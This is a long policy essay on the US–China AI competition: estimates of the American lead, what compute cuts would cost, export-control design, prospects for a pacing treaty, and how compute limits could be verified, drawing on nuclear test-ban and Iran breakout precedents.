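This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because he hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities. His November essay puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even using up the whole lead would at best give him the low end of what he wants. He proposes to gain more time in two ways, by having the United States seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

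### How large the lead is

Published estimates of the gap vary considerably. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at roughly two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, the former White House official Chris McGuire cited a joint US and British government assessment of Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model when he spoke. The assessment put it about six months behind American models in cyberattack skills. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold compute advantage was worth one to two years.

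ChinaTalk's estimate is derived in the most detail and separates what China has now from what it would have by itself. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, based on release dates. Because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release quickly, ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead.

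For the second part, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, the institute estimated that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of these months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That leaves about 6.5 months, roughly the gap that Epoch AI observed. This agreement is encouraging, but the distillation estimate rests on little evidence, mainly experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model.

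ChinaTalk suspects that the benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. A company that stays a few months behind can also buy older training data and practice environments cheaply, copy proven methods, and hear about new ones from former employees or spies. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely.

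A lead that stays constant in months can also widen in capability if progress speeds up. At the older pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a seven-month lead amounted to about 8 points. At the 27 points a year that METR's findings imply for Anthropic, the same lead would be about 16 points.

### What a slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute, or on their use of AI in research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so giving up a large share of compute shrinks the lead less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold compute advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table applies this rate to cuts in the compute that American laboratories use for research. The two right-hand columns differ in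 how much China gains by following, which is either a fixed 6.5 months or half of what the lead would otherwise be.

| Cut in American research compute | Remaining advantage | Lead if China could not follow | Lead if following is worth 6.5 months | Lead if following halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
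| 70% | 4.8 to 1 | 7.4 months | 0.9 months | 3.7 months |
| 90% | 1.6 to 1 | 2.2 months | None | 1.1 months |

A 70% cut is about as large as the one in Dean and Larsen's example. Under either assumption the American companies stay ahead, though by less than a month if following is worth a fixed 6.5 months. The last column is probably more accurate for deep cuts, because a follower has less to copy when the leader produces less. The calculation is crude because it assumes that China's compute does not grow relative to America's and treats all research compute as equally useful.

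ChinaTalk argues that delaying releases would sacrifice even less. If American laboratories held each new model for six more months of testing, Chinese laboratories would also go without it for those six months, and the balance might hardly change. But the delay would not slow research inside the laboratories.

Better defences against copying could also lengthen the lead. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards, which include hiding a model's full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough, since resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and users can still see a coding model's actions when its reasoning is hidden. If the defences did work, the lead could grow towards 13 months,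 long enough for a slowdown of about a year.

### How much lead is enough

Qian doubts that a larger lead would ever persuade Washington to slow down. Several people told Qian on a visit there that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing, but nobody could say how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic was no more precise when it wrote in May 2026 that it hoped democracies would secure a "commanding lead" by 2028.

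In Qian's account, the worry about China survives good news about the gap because people keep adding other Chinese advantages to it, most of which matter little at the frontier:

- **Talent.** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but power does not make up for missing chips and memory.
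- **Data.** Chinese text makes up about 1.1% of the web, and laboratories in both countries train largely on the same material.

Commercial interests also encourage the worry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. It acknowledges that some people who make this argument believe it.

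Qian's evidence weakens the claim that China is about to overtake, but it does not show that a seven-month lead can safely be given up. If the Asia Society figure of two to three months is right, there is very little lead to give up. Qian's objection is strongest against the form of Amodei's rule, which sets the permitted slowdown at the lead minus whatever reserve a government wants to keep. Unless someone specifies the reserve, it can grow as fast as the lead and keep the permitted slowdown at zero. Amodei wants the largest possible lead in order to have room to slow down, but anyone who values the lead for its own sake can use the same argument to justify never slowing down.

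### Export controls as one-sided limits

The United States already limits China's compute without China's consent. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes two ways to size these limits. Under a sliding scale, China may buy chips that are a certain distance behind the best, so the permitted level rises as chips improve and the gap stays about the same. Under a freeze in place, the permitted level stays fixed and the gap widens every year. The Biden administration moved from the sliding scale to the freeze in October 2022. Rhodium regards the Trump administration's decision to allow sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, as a return to the sliding scale.

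In January 2025 the Biden administration also tried to limit quantities in third countries. Its AI diffusion rule exempted 18 close allies and gave most other countries an allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents each for 2025 to 2027, which companies could exceed only with special authorisation. The largest American cloud companies could get a general authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries and to keep the largest data centres under friendly control. At a third of full speed, 50,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, roughly the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, and negotiated separate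 deals instead. ChinaTalk's *Just Count the Server Racks* examined the first of these, with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

The terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China cap shipments at 50% of sales to American customers. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes this cap as one of three conditions under which the Commerce Department began reviewing licences case by case in January 2026. The other two are that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export and that the US government collects 25% of the value. The cap applies to new sales, so it does not fix the ratio between the two countries' total stocks. If regulators count only H200s on both sides, the cap will also tighten without a rule change as American customers move to newer chips.

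So far, Beijing has made the cap irrelevant. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, about as much computing power as Broadcom shipped in TPUs in the third quarter. But the Chinese government indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional cases. In May, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no sale had gone through, according to The Washington Times. In September, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Beijing was still avoiding the chips to develop its own industry. In effect, China is turning down chips it is allowed to buy because it does not want to depend on a supplier that can change the limit.

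Renting was the larger gap in the controls. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply about two-fifths of China's AI compute. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule caps this renting and also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If the rule removed all the rented compute, the American advantage would grow from 16 to 1 to about 27 to 1, adding two and a half months to the lead at 3.25 months per doubling. The real effect will be smaller because the rule doesn't cover chips in the United States, so Chinese companies could rent them in Virginia instead of Malaysia.

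### Whether China would sign for second place

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be ready to threaten throttling, meaning that it would hold China's AI development back, to get an agreement that slows both countries. This turns Katō Tomosaburō's test into a bargaining strategy. China will sign if the deal is better than what it expects without one, and the threat of throttling makes China expect a worse outcome without a deal.

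The Japanese experience supports the premise. Japan signed for 60%, but its navy never accepted that limit, and the treaty lasted only until officers who wanted equality prevailed. The Soviet case seems to worry Beijing too. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalled telling a Chinese counterpart how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, describes China's strategy as accepting a gap of one or two years for about a decade while it builds up its chip industry. But a government that accepts being behind while it catches up could still refuse to sign a treaty that forbids it to catch up.

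Chinese officials have objected mainly to the terms on which Americans propose to slow down. Two days after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that the next day he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. Around the same time, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a field of great-power rivalry and asked for closer supervision of algorithms and computing infrastructure, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). Neither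 official endorsed or rejected a specific limit.

State newspapers were blunter. Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" China's progress first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). China Daily compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It still supported cooperation between the two countries on risks that neither could manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that if a safety proposal also protects the American lead, Beijing will probably judge it by its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. An equal ceiling would remove much of this objection, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

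The threat has weaknesses. China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and Chan points out in the NDTV report that American data centres depend on Chinese components. China's efforts to replace foreign chips also weaken the threat each year, so it is most useful if Washington uses it soon. On 9 September, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to put pressure on Chinese companies, while offering constructive talks on the basis of equality (OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*).

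Salib's strategy also requires the United States to stop throttling once China complies, and Washington has shown little willingness to trade its controls away. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that export controls that are national security issues were "off the table" in the trade talks, The Korea Times reported. Treasury Secretary Bessent pushed through the November rule just before he met Chinese officials to discuss AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). That timing would suit a bargaining threat, but the administration has not said what China could do to have the rule lifted. Amodei, too, would keep the controls in place while seeking coordination. If the controls would continue after China agreed to slow down, China would get no relief from them by signing.

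## How small a limit can be verified

Two governments that agree on a ratio or ceiling for AI compute will find large violations easier to detect than small ones. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips covers a large site and draws about 100 megawatts of power, while a facility with 100 chips looks like any other commercial property from outside. A treaty may need to stop violations too small to detect.

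To check a compute limit, inspectors have to find undeclared facilities, keep track of the chips they know about, and check what those chips did. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how each task changes as the limit gets smaller. They argue that inspectors must control the chips wherever someone has enough of them to break an agreement. They sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals by task and looked for the facility size at which each measure stops working. The proposals focus mostly on chips that inspectors already control, and less on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

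### Keeping track of known chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could enforce almost any limit on chips that are already under control. Following MIRI's draft treaty, they assume that owners would have to move their AI chips to monitored facilities, where inspectors, cameras and meters could watch every chip. Inspectors would switch off any chips whose activity they could not identify, and could cut power to the whole site as a last resort. Enforcing a lower limit would still be possible, but more expensive because more people own enough chips to break it. The argument covers only specialised AI chips, and they leave open whether gaming chips could also be used to break a limit.

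Inspectors could track new chips from the factory because very few companies can make them. TSMC makes most advanced chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the necessary memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could register each chip at the factory, check that it reached a monitored site and, in the worst case, halt production. Secret factories are not a serious worry for now, because a plant that can make frontier chips is too large and complex to build unnoticed.

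This argument is weaker for an agreement with China, which increasingly makes its own AI chips. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### The detection floor

As limits get smaller, finding hidden facilities is the first verification task to fail. If nobody tries to hide them, facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and much harder to detect below that. If someone does try, inspectors could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. These figures are the best public estimate of the detection floor, the size below which inspectors cannot be confident of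 finding a hidden facility.

Investigators can draw on sales records, building permits, company documents, intelligence and whistleblowers. They can also look for physical signs, especially cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents turns about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat but needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. It usually has large cooling towers, whereas only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings. Smaller data centres use much the same cooling as many ordinary businesses.

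Electricity records give a second, independent signal, if the local utility cooperates. A 2023 estimate counted 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100-equivalents. Inspectors looking for a 0.1-megawatt facility would therefore have over 20 times as many data centres to check, as well as the many other businesses that use as much power around the clock.

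The figure of 10,000 comes from a single piece of open research. Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four sites are too few to establish exactly where detection starts to fail. They add that more effort might find smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities. The smallest detectable site could therefore be smaller than this research suggests. But a government that relied on secret methods would find it hard to show the public, or a third country, that it had found everything.

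Counting chips gives a rough upper bound on how many could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its count to their owners. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips is 100 times the number in the smallest facility that satellites reliably find.

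It is also easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities that housed only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. On 3 December 2026, its catalogue covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30% to 79%), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but coverage has clearly improved. Most of the sites are in the United States, so the catalogue would help a Chinese inspector more than an American one.

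### Six ways to check declared chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to learn what the chips were used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways, or layers, of doing so. The study covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, not small clusters. Any one layer, fully built, could in principle verify compliance, and using several would protect against the failure of one.

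| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it does | Some features already common | The other side may not trust the manufacturer; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange and compare it with declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
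| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how much work a cluster did in total | Needs development | Needs a trusted cluster for rerunning declared work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Usable with little preparation | Fails if few people know, or all are loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Usable with little preparation | Some people lie well |
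| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Already in use | Hard for third parties to confirm |

In the sensor layer, the operator declares every job, and inspectors rerun a sample on chips they trust to check that each was what the operator claimed. Meters then estimate how much work the whole cluster did. If the declared jobs add up to that total, the operator had no capacity left for a secret one. But if the estimate is off by 5% for a cluster of 100,000 chips, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. Auditing a company's own logs, as Dean and Larsen propose, has a similar margin of error and depends more on the company's honesty.

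Some of the missing technology has started to appear. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that looks for the regular rhythm a training run produces in a building's power use. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96% of simulated training runs in clusters that had declared only inference, with a 1% false alarm rate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used readings from an Nvidia H200 on a test bench, where conditions are very different from those in a working data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for network taps to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that an operator can show it ran nothing undeclared. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the declared work was allowed.

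Sensors outside the chip have the advantage that their readings do not pass through hardware the operator controls. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) calls it an open question how tightly these readings can limit a dishonest operator. Security features inside chips also have gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that the protected mode of current AI chips did not yet cover work spread across several chips, which includes all large training runs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. If someone broke the encryption built into a chip, the owner would have to replace the chip.

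### How optimistic to be

A large group led from Oxford reached a more hopeful conclusion. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately made the problem hard by assuming four things:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better methods quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do.
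- Militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for their most secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that work in detail.

Under these assumptions, they found that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states probably could after about five years of serious effort. They expected verification of rules on AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

The plan depends on a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Suppose China wants to show that a model complies with the rules without handing it over. As the model trains, a program or network device produces a short string of characters from the code, data and parameters. The string reveals nothing about the originals, but changing them would produce a different string. China gives the string to the United States and later loads the originals into the neutral data centre. There,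 a program confirms that they match the string and runs tests that both sides have agreed on, and only the results leave the building.

The strings could come from security features in existing chips or from new devices in the network. New devices would avoid the need to trust the chips, since nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce such devices in as little as several months, because the devices don't need the most advanced factories. But they acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of using the devices at scale.

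Other experts are less sure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported that some experts thought hardware verification between rival states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible. The hopeful studies are also not fully independent. Miles Brundage is an author of both the six-layer study and the Oxford report, and Harack, Trager, Brundage and Baker all took part in the roundtable behind the UN brief. The field is small, and no government has yet tested its main ideas on a rival's data centre.

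The Oxford plan mostly concerns chips whose location inspectors already know. Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence to find undeclared sites, so sites below a certain size could still go undetected. They also assume that developers can link data centres to train one large model, which makes missing small sites more serious.

### Chips that report on themselves

A more ambitious version of the first layer would build inspection into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this a flexHEG. A flexHEG puts an AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor that handles all data going in or out. This guarantee processor uses a secret key to sign statements about what the chip has done. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes the key so that it can no longer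 sign anything, and it could also disable the chip permanently.

Attestation can combine statements from thousands of devices into a single claim, for example that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained it. The owner or a group of governments could also program the devices to enforce rules, for example by blocking training runs above a limit. The devices might need a software update every three months or so to keep working, which would give whoever approves the updates power over them.

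Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect a secure one to take several years, and early versions might be less secure. An interim system could combine existing security features with locks, seals and cameras. Both sides could trust the devices only if the design were public and inspectors took apart samples to check that they matched it. MIRI's researchers also doubt that today's AI chips could withstand a determined state.

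Even a perfect flexHEG would have two weaknesses. It can report only on the computation, so it could not show whether someone searching for software flaws meant to fix them or exploit them. It also has no effect on chips that lack the device, so a country that makes its own chips could gradually leave the scheme by producing ordinary ones. FlexHEGs could make a very small limit enforceable on the chips that carry them, but they would not reduce the smallest amount of compute that can be detected on other chips.

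### Checking a ban on research

A ban on algorithm research is harder to check than a cap on chips, because much of the work happens in people's heads and on clusters too small to find reliably. Scher lists 28 ways to check such a ban, which fall into four groups: detecting covert projects, monitoring declared organisations, checking declared chips, and keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective tools against covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the money collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

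For declared laboratories, he favours automated tools that read research code and monitor what people ask AI models to do, with humans stepping in only when something looks wrong. Inspectors could also check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. Covert research is vulnerable to such checks because a discovery made on a few chips is worth most when used to train a large model. If all the largest clusters are monitored, the discoverer would have to reveal the method or train in a secret facility.

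A ban would also deter people who do not want to break the law. Scher guesses that research effort on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. He thinks perhaps tens of thousands of researchers would need watching, which is few enough for interviews and auditors to make sense. The estimate assumes that humans still do most of the research. Once AI systems can do it, a covert project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and inspectors would lose most of the people who could blow the whistle or be interviewed. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that the layers of verification that rely on people, which are the easiest to start with, may lose value soonest.

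### The cost of looking

Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre obeys the rules can also learn things its owner wants to keep secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason states seldom agree to limit arms. A deal has to reveal enough for one side to trust it, but not so much that the other side becomes easier to attack.

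They set this out in a model in which one state might arm secretly while another watches. An attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and the other state then knows. If the attempt fails, the other state still detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount for time, a deal without inspections holds only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the chance that cheating comes to light multiplied by S, the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, which the cheater could lose. On the right side, G is the cheater's gain if it succeeds in arming, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10%. The watching state must then detect at least 44% of failed attempts. If G rises to 80, it must detect 67%, and if G is above 110, even perfect detection is not enough.

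Inspections raise τ, but they may also help the watching state to fight or out-arm the other, which gives the watching state a reason to abandon the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that in some cases no degree of openness can both verify the limit and avoid this danger. They find this trade-off in Iraq, which obstructed inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The trade-off also helps explain why the Washington Naval Treaty limited only capital ships. Governments could count those through ordinary spying, so nobody had to admit inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

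Satellites can see large data centres, as they can battleships, but they cannot show what a data centre is doing, and a commercial cluster may also work for an intelligence agency. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, explains how even narrow reports could give away more than intended. Monthly totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of idle or broken chips might show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. Better AI analysis helps inspectors recognise a forbidden training run, but it also helps spies combine the same data with power use, hiring and satellite images. A government must also consider what its rival's future AI systems could infer from data it hands over today.

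The article proposes monitoring that reports only whether the inspected side is complying, and that lets that side confirm what was recorded and kept. The neutral data centre and the flexHEG are both meant to do this, but nobody has shown that either would hold up against a capable state. Governments could also limit what inspections reveal in simpler ways, such as keeping AI chips away from secret military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend.

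The model also shows why AI could be a harder case than earlier weapons. If a government believes a lead in AI would give it lasting dominance, G is very large, and the required level of detection may be impossible to reach. The War on the Rocks article makes a similar point about a deal requiring only advance warning of large training runs. Such a deal would appeal to governments that expected any lead to be temporary, but a leader that expected to stay ahead would have no reason to sign.

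### Three inspections or seven

Even where inspection works, someone has to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. In 1958 experts from both sides agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But the instruments could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites.

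*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives the usual American figure in the early 1960s as 20 inspections a year, meant to sample about 20% of unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. In December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he believed he was accepting an American offer, after informal talks without an interpreter left the Soviets thinking that the United States would settle for two to four. The American negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten. The United States came down to seven in February 1963 (Time, *World Test Ban Chronology*), and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

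A simple calculation shows what was at stake. It assumes that inspectors choose at random among 100 unexplained events and always recognise a test when they visit its site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

On these assumptions, probably neither three nor seven inspections would have caught a single test, though seven would have had an even chance of detecting a series. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious events, but they might also have inspected the site of a test and missed it. No measurement could show that a 53% chance was enough and a 27% chance was not. Some American officials were willing to accept an imperfect system because the risk of being caught would discourage cheating, but conservative Republican senators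 wanted certainty. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that the country would be in more danger without a treaty than with one.

Khrushchev's number had no better scientific basis. He regarded more than three inspections as spying, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". President Dwight Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev withdrew his offer of even two or three inspections in July 1963. The treaty signed the next month banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not the underground tests that needed inspectors.

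Negotiators on AI would face the same choice. A power-monitoring system with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied once to 1,000 honest clusters, would raise about ten false alarms. If a treaty allowed seven visits a year, inspectors could not follow up all ten. Inspectors would have one advantage over the seismologists, because a training run lasts for weeks and can be measured many times, whereas an explosion is over in an instant.

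### Limits below the floor

The proposed limits exceed the detection floor by widely varying amounts. Some proposals restrict the speed of a single cluster as well as capping training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list the figures from a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues and another by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The table converts them to H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Largest cluster allowed | Size at which licensing or monitoring begins |
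|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 |
| MIRI | Not specified | 16 |

Inspectors could probably find a cluster that exceeded either of the two ceilings if nobody tried to hide it. The sizes in the last column are 10 to about 600 times smaller than the floor. A government could enforce rules at those sizes on companies that declare their chips, but it could not confirm by searching a rival's territory that no unlicensed clusters existed there.

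The floor also matters for a cap on a country's total stock. If each side may hold 10 million H100-equivalents, a hidden facility of 100,000 adds 1% to the cheater's stock. If each may hold only 100,000, the same facility doubles it. Because the floor applies to each facility separately, several hidden facilities below the floor could together exceed it.

A limit below the detection floor therefore has to rest on trust or on control of known chips. Trust may be enough between allies, but hardly between the United States and China. Control of known chips could support a much lower limit if inspectors register nearly every chip when it is made and can later account for it. Chips sold before registration begins would remain the weak point until they wore out or became obsolete, and each year without registration adds millions more. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments start tracking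 chips now, which they could do long before they agree on a limit.

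## Breakout time and the margin for cheating

A treaty can survive some hidden AI chips if they would take so long to produce anything dangerous that other governments could find them and act first. The time a cheater needs is called the breakout time. Negotiators who want this margin estimate how many months governments would need to notice a violation, confirm it and respond, then choose a limit that makes the breakout time longer than that. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose main limits negotiators chose in this way.

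### Sizing the Iran deal

About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, and a nuclear weapon normally needs uranium that is about 90% U-235. Iran raised the share with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. In the talks, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A former US nuclear official explained in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) that American negotiators had instructions to raise breakout time from weeks to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. The official said negotiators could allow Iran more uranium if it gave up some centrifuges, and breakout time would stay the same.

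Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), put the work for one bomb at about 5,000 units if Iran started from natural uranium. Each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges did at most about one unit a year, so

breakout time in years = 5,000 ÷ (centrifuges × units per centrifuge per year)

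| Centrifuges running | From natural uranium | Starting from low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (all Iran's first-generation machines) | 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 9,000 (those running in 2015) | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
| 6,500 (terms the press reported before the deal) | 9 months | 7 to 8 months, with 500 kg |

The final deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of these centrifuges for ten years, which gives a breakout time of 11.9 months by the same formula. It also cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium from about 12,000 kg to 300 kg, at no more than 3.67% U-235. Those 300 kg gave Iran a small head start, but its centrifuges had sometimes averaged only 0.75 units a year, and at that rate breakout would have taken nearly 16 months.

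Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, wrote that the one-year target was meant to leave enough time to organise an international reaction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Heinonen divided the year into detection time and action time. If Iran cheated openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran hid its cheating, laboratories would need at least two months to analyse samples from the sites, and a second round would take another month. Heinonen thought this could leave governments only three or four months to act, which he called extremely short.

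A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time had also been useful for explaining and selling the deal. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* objects that no government would risk everything on a single untested bomb, and that building several would take longer. The figure also assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although US intelligence had long thought it more likely to use secret ones. The caps therefore dealt with an open breakout, while inspections had to deal with a secret one, which specialists call a "sneak-out".

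President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By March 2022, US officials put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. They also said that returning to the old limits would no longer restore the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Israeli and American airstrikes hit Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors had not returned there when the Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026.

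### How much material, and how soon

A "significant quantity" is one of two standards that the IAEA uses together to describe a serious violation. It is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one explosive device, allowing for losses in manufacture. The amount is 25 kg of U-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kg for plutonium, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

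The other standard, detection time, should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon if it had already built and tested everything else it needs, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. The agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within one month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors can check less often when the material is further from being a weapon.

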